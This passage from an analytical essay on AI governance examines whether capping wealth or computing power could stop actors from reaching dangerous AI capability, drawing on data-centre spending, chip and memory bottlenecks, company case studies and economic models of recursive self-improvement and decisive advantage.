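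Three cases can't settle the matter, particularly since in two of them the enforcers had just won a war against the country they were limiting. They could fly over Iraq and had garrisons in Germany. A world authority facing an undefeated great power would be closer to the position of CoCom, which could not inspect anything on Soviet territory. The one clear failure was in Germany between the wars, where narrow limits applied to a rich industrial country that rearmed within a few years once nobody was checking. The limits failed because the checking stopped, but a future authority's checking could realistically lapse after a decade too, and an authority that expects to lose interest has some reason to prefer a limit that would take its rival longer to undo.

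How far the record applies to a technology that replaces labour depends on why wealth used to convert slowly into dangerous capability. Beckley's net resources are smaller than gross ones because a country has to feed, govern and defend the people who produce its wealth. If machines produce most of the wealth, an actor could keep much more of its output for other purposes, particularly a firm or government that doesn't need the consent of the people it no longer employs. The low leakage rates that economists found for aid reflect the claims that finance ministers, voters and teachers had on the money. Some of that restraint would weaken if a government no longer needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

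Inspection has depended on people too. In Iraq, inspectors could interview scientists from the secret programmes, and one insider's defection did more to expose the anthrax than years of visits. A weapons programme staffed mostly by AI would have fewer people who could be interviewed or defect. The know-how that Bucy wanted to protect spread slowly because it was held by engineers and built into factories, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy in hours. A narrow cap on AI would therefore have to rely more on controlling physical things such as chips, power stations and buildings, as nuclear controls do with uranium and plutonium.

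The German steel ceiling is a warning about that approach as well. It hurt because steel went into almost everything. If AI comes to do most of the work in an economy, the same will be true of computing power, and a ceiling on chips will also limit exports, wages and the supply of food, as the Allies' ceiling on steel did. The Allies could raise theirs because the danger from German steel had receded. With AI, the amount of computing power that people need to prosper may be rising while the amount that is enough to be dangerous is falling.

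## Tracing how money becomes AI capability

How much a cap on computing power would hurt, and whether a cap on wealth could do the same job, depends on how money is turned into AI. A government or company that wants a powerful model needs chips, buildings and electricity for them, staff who know how to use them, and data, and it then has to train and run the model. It can get some of these inputs within weeks, but others take years, and a few can't be bought at any price.

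A handful of companies now do this on a scale that few governments could match. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), four American companies plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centres. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total, which includes some spending on warehouses and foreign sites, is about 2.3% of American GDP, assuming a GDP of $32 trillion.

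The share of American GDP spent on data centres may rise. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that it will average 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2032. For comparison, railways took 2.2% between 1870 and 1890, and highways 1.1% between 1956 and 1973, according to his figures in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). But the projection assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, and they may not.

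An actor can also spend far more than it owns. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly the whole sum. Of that, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying.

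So a cap on Anthropic's own income would not have kept *W* down, because *W* consisted mostly of other people's savings. An authority would have had to cap lending too. But credit helps an open commercial actor much more than a hidden one. Anthropic's lenders expected to be repaid from its customers' payments, and a secret weapons programme has no customers to show a bank.

### Chips and memory

Most of the money goes to computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion pays for the equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for the power connection.

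A company can buy finished chips from Nvidia if it has a place in the queue. Designing a chip takes two or three years and several hundred million dollars, which many companies could afford and a few have managed. The ability to manufacture advanced chips is much harder to buy. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020. Despite spending billions of dollars and having more experience than any competitor, it didn't reach volume production there until the end of 2024.

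Leading-edge factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it ships about 50 a year at more than $200 million each. A rich newcomer might outbid an existing chip maker for a few, but it would then need years to learn to use them well. A country can't buy any if the Dutch government forbids sales to it.

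At the moment, though, memory is the scarcest part of the supply chain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make about 90% of the world's DRAM. AI data centres will take about 70% of this year's supply, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

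SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* adds that long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028, and that a new $13 billion plant won't open until 2030. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* reports that 14 customers have booked all of the company's output up to 2029. The two accounts don't agree, but a new buyer would struggle to get memory under either.

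*Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the contract price of a common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. In the same article, the head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory company, warns that some customers may not find chips in 2027 even if they are willing to pay.

This affects the conversion rate because, when supply can't grow, extra money mostly raises the price. One rich buyer can still get more memory by outbidding the others, but buyers can't all get more at once. So in the short run, general growth doesn't add many dangerous machines, while a change in who is rich can quickly change who owns the existing ones. Over five years, higher prices do lead to new factories, but manufacturers are building them cautiously, since a plant takes three to five years and the boom may have ended by then. *Beyond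 the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk of overcapacity.

### Buildings and electricity

Companies can turn money into data centers quite quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and permits, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

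Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Elon Musk's xAI has about 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in Memphis, and OpenAI has about 824 at its site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should overtake all three in 2028, with about 2,263 megawatts. Epoch's individual estimates could be off by a factor of 1.4 or more in one case out of five.

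Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. On its assumptions about prices and use, the site consumes about 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs roughly $590 million, or 7% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the site's annual cost by only about 7%.

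An owner can't easily buy a quick connection to the grid. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's work, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. Many developers want to avoid the grid by generating power on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants and are building 5.6 gigawatts.

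These delays already affect company spending. Microsoft had the money, but in October it cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Developers also need permission from the people who live nearby. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* counts 58 gigawatts under construction in the United States and 65 in operation. It also reports that nine states, with 41% of the planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. October was still the second-biggest month on record for new construction, so the pauses haven't yet had much effect.

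### People, data and training

Perhaps a few thousand people have the experience to train a frontier model. A company that pays enough can hire them away from a competitor in weeks, though some won't move for any sum. Hiring doesn't increase their number, and it takes most of a decade to educate a new researcher and give them practice on large machines. The shortage would ease if AI systems took over more of the researchers' work.

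Data costs less than chips. Developers collected much of the public internet for little more than the cost of storing it. They buy other text from publishers, and they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. That was a record for a copyright case, but less than a twentieth of what Anthropic's lenders committed for chips. Records of how people use a product and where it fails are harder to get, because a company first needs a product with millions of users.

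The main training run of a large model takes a few months. Adding chips shortens it only up to a point, because the chips constantly exchange results and spend more time waiting as their number grows. Developers then spend further months refining and testing the model. The run may also produce a poor model, in which case a bigger budget mainly lets them try again.

After training, the developer can copy the model for free and run as many copies as its chips can handle. Most customers skip the earlier steps and rent copies from a developer within minutes, which is by far the quickest way for an ordinary business to turn money into AI labour. But the developer decides what the copies will refuse to do, and can close the account. Someone who wants a capability that no developer will rent out has to go through the earlier steps themselves or steal a model.

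### What ten billion dollars buys

At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, a buyer that wants its own machines could spend $10 billion on a site that draws about 244 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead take a sixth of that, leaving 203 megawatts for computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the site could power about 1,430 racks, or 103,000 chips.

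Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,160 per megawatt of computing power. At that ratio, the buyer's site would hold about 235,000. Each costs a little over $42,000, close to the $40,000 that Arven paid in the invented case.

The price per gigawatt is uncertain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which would give the buyer anywhere from 170 to 290 megawatts. For Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a price from Foxconn, which assembles the racks. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure may be a little low because it uses the same equipment cost as an earlier draft from March, before much of the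 rise in memory prices.

The buyer can move faster by spending everything on equipment, if it already has a building with power, or by renting. At Epoch's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, $10 billion would cover the cost of about 1.2 gigawatts for one year, which is more than the largest data centre in the world. A landlord would add a profit, so $10 billion would rent less than that.

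| How the buyer spends $10 billion | What it gets | How long it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a new site | About 235,000 H100-equivalents to keep | 18 to 24 months with a grid connection, five years or more if it must order gas turbines |
| Equips a building that already has power | About 350,000 H100-equivalents to keep | Four months to a year, if it can get the chips |
| Rents for one year | Up to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | Weeks, if any owner has that much free |

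The last condition is demanding because owners of large sites want long commitments. Anthropic signed a five-year deal to get its Google chips, and the company that supplies its data centres has taken on a ten-year lease at one of them.

If the chips at the buyer's own site ran for 90 days at about a third of their theoretical speed, they would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times what Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. At Epoch's yearly rate, those 90 days cost about $430 million. So a buyer that wants only one such model, and can find someone to rent it a comparable site, needs less than a twentieth of the $10 billion.

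Afterwards the site could run copies of the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that a server with eight chips similar to the H100 produced about 14,800 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, one chip supports about 37 copies. If half the chips are busy reading input, the site could run more than four million copies of a model like DeepSeek's. A leading model of 2026 probably needs much more computing power to run, and if it needs ten times as much, the number falls to about 430,000. The number of human workers each copy replaces varies a great deal with the work.

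A limit on *W* therefore looks like a weak barrier. At the average military share in Collier and Hoeffler's data, $10 billion is the yearly military budget of an economy about the size of Finland's. If an authority set the forbidden level near what this site can do, and sellers were willing, dozens of countries could already afford to cross it, so a freeze on world output would come too late.

### Where money converted well and where it didn't

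Meta had the money, the chips and a respected research group, but the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed most people who tried them. Meta had given a public ranking site a specially tuned version, which made the ordinary version look worse by comparison, and it delayed the largest model. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers $100 million or more. The new laboratory released a much stronger model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

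So it took Meta about ten months to turn money into a working team, even though it already had the chips. Even then, it got little capability for its money. Meta told investors in October that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run", though it expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper within a year. Other companies got more from the same chips, which suggests that Meta's constraint in 2025 was skill or organization.

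xAI shows how quickly a very rich latecomer can move. Musk founded it in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI began. For its first data centre, Colossus 1, xAI took over an empty appliance factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines on trailers so that it didn't have to wait for the grid. By its own account the work took 122 days. Musk also had Nvidia send to his other companies thousands of chips that Tesla had reserved, according to emails that CNBC reported in 2024. Epoch's record has the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time.

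That is about 19 months from the company's public launch to the frontier. An authority that needed two years to notice and respond would have been too late, though noticing would have been easy because Musk talked about the project constantly. xAI has been less successful at winning customers than at building machines quickly, and Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, is still increasing the budget. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports plans for $88 billion of investment this year and $278 billion next year.

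DeepSeek got much more for its money, though less than its reported training cost implies. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, cost $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips for about two months. The model roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before. But the $5.6 million leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began in 2022, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the group's spending on servers at over $1 billion.

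DeepSeek also had the advantage of following competitors whose results showed what could be done, and any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach every year. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on shipping advanced chips was. Belmor is in the same position, except that DeepSeek got more out of the chips it had.

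Mistral, a French company, is a clear example of skill attracting capital. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. By December, small sums had been enough for Mistral to release a model that matched GPT-3.5, which was then about a year old, on most of the tests Mistral published. Mistral has since raised far more, including €1.3 billion from ASML in 2025, but its models still trail the leading American ones.

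The Gulf states are in the opposite position, with a great deal of capital and few researchers. In September 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The model was briefly among the best openly available. Since then the Emirates have mostly invested in capability that others develop. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and a large campus under construction in Abu Dhabi will house American chips for American companies to use. Those chips can be imported only under American licences.

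A shareholder in OpenAI gets a share of its profits but can't order it to train a weapon. Similarly, hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control over what is trained there. Kiplinger lists a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 584,000 H100-equivalents, among the five largest, yet Malaysia isn't generally considered a leading AI power. The Gulf's experience suggests that an authority that judged countries by their wealth would overrate the AI capability of those that depend on foreign suppliers, and the same measure would have underrated DeepSeek.

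### General and specific inputs

Economic growth increases the supply of some inputs in this chain but not others. General inputs, such as power stations, electrical transformers, concrete and construction crews, have many uses. A country that doubles its income will have more of them whether or not it cares about AI, and it can switch them to AI when it likes. Specific inputs, such as lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and the few thousand experienced researchers, have little use outside chips and AI and come from very few places. A country doesn't acquire them by getting richer at other things.

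China has a price advantage over the United States in construction but a disadvantage in chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. Huawei's best system costs about $8 million, while Bernstein estimates the hardware cost of an Nvidia rack at $3.4 million. The Huawei system has nearly twice the raw speed but uses much more electricity. A rich economy makes general inputs such as construction cheap, but at the time of that comparison China's had not made specific inputs such as chips cheap or plentiful.

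The argument for capping wealth would be weak if all dangerous capability depended on buying specific new inputs. *T* would then be the time it takes to get lithography machines or a research team, and general prosperity would hardly shorten it. Memory is a partial exception, because manufacturers make high-bandwidth and ordinary memory from the same silicon wafers and can shift production between them.

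The finished AI chip is a larger exception. Making it takes a highly specialised process, but once it is in a data centre it can be used to answer customers' questions, write software or do accounts, and its owner can switch it to training a forbidden model without changing any hardware. The delay in getting chips therefore gives an authority time to act only against actors that don't have them yet. A company that already runs a large data centre for customers can convert it as quickly as it can stop serving them.

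The world's stock of AI chips is already large. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an Epoch estimate that some 60 large sites, including those still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That puts the world total near 44 million, of which the 235,000 in the $10 billion example would be about 0.5%. Not all of the rest could be used to train one large model, because chips scattered over many small sites exchange results too slowly. But the biggest sites have the fast connections needed, and companies are expanding those sites fastest, to serve ordinary customers.

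## Testing whether wealth and capability feed each other

Payments from ordinary customers help AI companies buy more chips, so better AI may earn more money, which pays for still better AI. If this loop is strong, growth in ordinary wealth keeps adding to dangerous capability, and an authority that ignores wealth will face stronger rivals every year. But the authority can interrupt the loop where companies spend money on hardware. It would have more trouble if AI did the research that produces the next AI. Capability might then grow with little extra money, and a cap on wealth would do little to slow it.

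### Whether AI lets money buy talent

The blogger L Rudolf L's December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, started from the kind of difficulty that Meta had in buying a working AI team. He thought money would matter more once there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though some people expected it to stop mattering. He used "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software as well as the money that pays for them.

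He argued that talent is hard to buy because a rich person with no expertise often can't tell who is good. The best people are scarce, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. AI would remove most of these obstacles. A buyer could rent a thousand copies of one good system instead of finding a thousand good engineers, and wouldn't lose them to more interesting jobs.

Mistral's founders, for example, could raise money before they had a product because investors had few other ways to get people with their experience. An investor who could rent equally good researchers by the hour would have had less reason to give the founders a large share of the company. The original argument's conversion rate *r* would then rise, and its conversion time *T* would fall. The change would be largest for actors with plenty of money and few researchers, such as the Gulf states.

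L Rudolf L mainly feared that states would lose their reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed. He worried less about weapons, and less about poverty because governments could afford to support everyone out of what AI produced. He also feared that newcomers would find it harder to rise by talent, which might make the present distribution of power permanent. These are reasons to limit concentrations of wealth even if nobody ever builds a machine with a banned capability.

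Some readers thought L Rudolf L had exaggerated the power of money. One pointed out that making more chips still takes factories, electricity and rare earth minerals. L Rudolf L replied that factories and power plants are capital too. That answers the objection to his claim, but an authority still cares whether money can buy the capital this month or whether it takes five years to build.

Another reader made almost the same point about power as Baldwin. An ice cream truck and a rare earth refinery are both capital, but which one a person owns will matter much more once everybody can get labour easily. On this view, AI makes labour fungible but leaves existing chokepoints in place.

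A third reader expected AI to make people more equal at first, because one competent user of Claude can now match the output of a traditional legal team, which mainly the rich could afford before. L Rudolf L agreed that this was a large benefit. Wider access to expertise is less reassuring when the expertise is in making weapons, because cheap expert labour raises *r* for poor actors as well as rich ones, and a cap on large fortunes would not affect the poor ones.

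### How much of its own research AI does

L Rudolf L's argument assumes AI that can replace nearly all human labour, and AI companies are trying hardest to build it for their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, collects the evidence on their progress. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Claude completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads".

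The 26% is hard to interpret because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because the figure measures how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the research advances. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still wait just as long for its training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

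Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how much AI would have to speed up research for progress to accelerate on its own. In this loop, researchers find a better algorithm, which produces a more capable model from the same compute, and the model helps them find the next algorithm. The loop can accelerate without more people or chips only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

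One number is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Another is how much capability a better algorithm adds. They estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' benchmark results into one score. In their units, that is 6.5. The third is how much extra research effort researchers get from a model one point better. Nobody has measured it well, but given the other two estimates, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

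They then roughly estimated the productivity gain per point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded. This is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much their tools help them, and a fourfold gain in engineering amounts to less than a fourfold gain in research. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise in the gain per point.

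The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research, for which Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At 1.9 the threshold falls to about 8%, so the 9% would already be enough. They think productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably getting close.

They calculate that if AI did all the research and the returns stayed in that range, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, provided nothing else held it up. The compute that one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people it employs. Even allowing for a large error in that estimate, money spent on compute would buy far more researchers than money spent on hiring.

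A shortage of compute is the most important thing that might hold back an explosion driven by better software alone. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if the experiments have to grow along with the training runs, better software won't be enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. A developer that stopped adding chips would then go on discovering better algorithms for a while, but its models would stop improving. Real algorithms have helped more at large scale than at small, which fits the example to some degree. But developers may have looked mainly for algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips.

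According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), physical steps such as making better chips can't speed up without limit, so they would slow any self-improvement that depends on them. The more research depends on chips, the more a narrow cap on chips would also restrain an intelligence explosion. If research could keep advancing on a fixed stock of chips, the authority would need to restrict the research itself.

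### What happens when money joins the loop

In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let capability earn money that buys more compute. The money can be a country's output or a single company's revenue. The strengths of the research and money loops add together, so progress could accelerate even if neither loop was strong enough to sustain the acceleration alone.

They didn't measure the strength of the money loop, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With a 9% gain in research effort per point, the research loop supplies about 0.6 of the 1 needed. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score on its index at about 15 points a year, so each point has come with about 7% more revenue. If companies increase their training compute in the same proportion, money supplies about another 0.5, and the total is about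 1. Extra compute for experiments would add a little.

This probably overstates the money loop. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, although many customers would eventually have signed up for last year's model. It also assumes that more revenue buys proportionally more chips, which doesn't hold for the industry as a whole while memory is scarce. Still, if money accounts for roughly half of the feedback, an authority could weaken the loop considerably by limiting what AI companies spend on compute, without limiting what anyone earns.

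The loop is much weaker for whole countries so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A country's general wealth still depends little on how good its AI is, though that may change quickly if AI can replace most workers.

### A leader and a follower

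In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled what happens when wealth and capability feed each other. He divided the world into a leading bloc and a following bloc, and asked when a small early lead in AI fades and when it grows until the follower can't catch up. He called the second outcome a decisive economic advantage.

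The model tracks gaps between the blocs in logarithms, so that a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of AI technology, *z* the gap in how widely each bloc deploys AI, *h* the gap in hardware and *y* the gap in income. Writing *x*′ for the yearly change in *x*, the equations are:

- Technology: *x*′ = φ + λx·*x* + β·min(*z*, *h*)
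- Deployment: *z*′ = ξ + ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- Hardware: *h*′ = ψ + μ·*y* + λh·*h*
- Income: *y* = α·κ + (1 − α)·(*x* + *z*)

φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative λx means the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, half of the technology gap closes in five years. A positive λx means a technology lead grows on its own, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

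The technology equation also includes β, which measures how much the leader learns by deploying AI. The leader can't learn from systems it has no hardware to run, so β multiplies the deployment gap or the hardware gap, whichever is smaller. In the deployment equation, ρ is how strongly better technology encourages people to use it, and τ slows deployment when it runs ahead of hardware.

Wealth affects capability through hardware. The reinvestment rate μ measures how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware. If the leader is twice as rich and μ is 0.1, the leader's hardware stock grows about 7 percentage points a year faster than the follower's from this effect alone. If μ is 0.003, it grows only about 0.2 points faster. Sytsma drew μ from between 0.003 and 0.1, a range he matched to AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. The low end is close to what the world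 spent on cloud computing in 2025, and he compared the high end to wartime mobilization.

In the income equation, κ is the gap in ordinary capital per person and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma set at 0.3. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, κ rises to match *x* + *z*, and the income gap is also *x* + *z*. When hardware limits deployment, *h* replaces *z*, so the income gap becomes *x* + *h*.

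With hardware scarce and capital quick to adjust, the technology and hardware gaps form a closed loop. They widen without limit when

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

or when λx + λh + μ is above zero. On the left of the inequality is the loop from income to hardware to learning. On the right is how quickly leads in technology and hardware fade, with μ offsetting some of the fading. What happens as μ falls depends on whether λx is negative or positive, as two of Sytsma's example cases show.

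Sytsma called the first a development flywheel. Technology and hardware leads both fade quickly (λx = λh = −0.2), but the leader learns a great deal by deploying AI (β = 0.9). The condition becomes 0.9μ > 0.04 − 0.2μ, so the gaps widen only if μ is above about 0.036. He set μ at 0.1, which is enough for the leader to pull away. If an authority lowered μ to 0.02, the leader's advantage would shrink, even if the leader could still get rich and spend its money on anything except AI hardware.

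In the intelligence explosion case, a technology lead widens itself (λx = 0.1), hardware leads fade slowly (λh = −0.1) and deployment teaches little (β = 0.1). The condition is 0.1μ > 0.1μ − 0.01, which is true for every μ, including zero. The leader pulls away even if it never spends any of its extra income on hardware. Solving the equations for a few values of μ gives the long-run rate at which the logarithmic gap changes:

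| Reinvestment rate μ | Development flywheel | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Grows 15% a year | Grows 16% a year |
| 0.036 | Stays about level | Grows 12% a year |
| 0.02 | Shrinks 6% a year | Grows 11% a year |
| 0 | Shrinks 20% a year | Grows 10% a year |

Because the gap is a logarithm, even the slowest growth in the right-hand column makes the lead grow quickly. At 10% a year, the gap doubles about every seven years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years, sixteenfold after 14 and 256-fold after 21.

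In the flywheel case, a narrow limit on reinvestment is enough, and income can stay uncapped. In the explosion case, that limit only slows the leader down. A cap on wealth wouldn't stop the leader from pulling away either, because income affects technology only through hardware, and the leader's advantage would grow even without new hardware. To prevent that, an authority would have to make λx negative, by spreading the technology or by stopping AI from improving itself.

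The 0.036 threshold is only a rough guide. By Sytsma's loose mapping, it is equivalent to spending about 3.6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, which happens to be the average share that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American data centres. It also applies only while hardware is scarce. If the leader has all the hardware it can use, the gap widens when βρ > λxλz, which in the flywheel case is 0.81 > 0.04. The lead then grows whatever μ is, until deployment runs into a shortage of hardware. A cap on reinvestment would therefore stop working for a time if cheaper or more efficient chips made hardware plentiful.

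### What the simulations add

Sytsma also ran the model 4,000 times with random parameters. In 2,024 of the runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. He then tested what the follower could do in those runs if it acted when the leader became five times as rich.

One policy, which he called full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and building programme. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of runs without an intelligence explosion and 6.2% of runs with one. In the remaining runs with an intelligence explosion, it delayed the gap by less than a year on average. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did worse, preventing the gap in 14.5% and 0.6%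 of runs respectively.

The strongest version of full-stack denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of explosion runs when the follower acted early, compared with 11.5% when it waited for the fivefold gap.

The results partly follow from the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so 62.5% of the draws were explosions before the model ran. This helps explain why explosions account for 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. To get the upper limit of 0.5, he assumed that automating research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.2 and far fewer draws would be explosions. The 67.5% is also a fraction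 of only about 80 runs, and a run counts as a success if the gap is below a hundredfold in year 20, even if it is still growing. In the flywheel example, the gap still grows about 6% a year under medium denial, down from 15%.

Sytsma's baseline model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. When he relaxed this assumption, a decisive advantage was still possible, but a lead in deployment added less to income while people still did much of the work. The baseline is therefore a better guide to a world after AGI than to 2026.

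A more serious problem for an authority considering a cap on chips is that hardware has no direct effect on technology in the model. Sytsma left this effect out because he couldn't separate it from the effects of deployment and income. A shortage of compute for experiments therefore can't slow an explosion in the model, so the model partly assumes its result that limiting hardware does little to stop one. If Cunningham and colleagues are right to worry about compute, a limit on chips would lower λx as well as μ, and the distinction between the two cases would be much less sharp.

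The model also measures relative income, so it is relevant to the danger of being overpowered but not to the danger of a catastrophe. If both blocs grew at the same very high rate, the model would show no gap, even though both could have reached the dangerous level *K*.

A widening gap threatens the authority if it is a treaty organisation and a private company or a single state has the lead. If the authority itself has the lead, the feedback between wealth and capability keeps everybody else weak without a cap, and the authority needs one mainly when others can catch up. Sytsma simulated policies for a follower trying to hold back a leader, so his results don't cover an authority trying to preserve its lead over rivals.

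### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

An actor might also dominate everyone else without building anything that a capability cap forbids, by growing to make up most of the world economy. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. But Davidson thinks that AI and robots able to do all human work would make growth accelerate, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

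His illustration uses hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If output starts at *Y*₀, then after *t* years it is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *k* is a constant. Suppose one country's economy is eight times the size of another's and starts growing at 4% a year, so the smaller one starts at 0.5%. The larger economy doubles in 12.5 years, then in about six, then in about three. After 24 years it is 25 times its original size and the smaller one has grown by about 14%, so the ratio between them has risen from 8 to about 176. The formula gives infinite output in year 25, which can't happen, but the larger country can become dominant by following it only part of the way.

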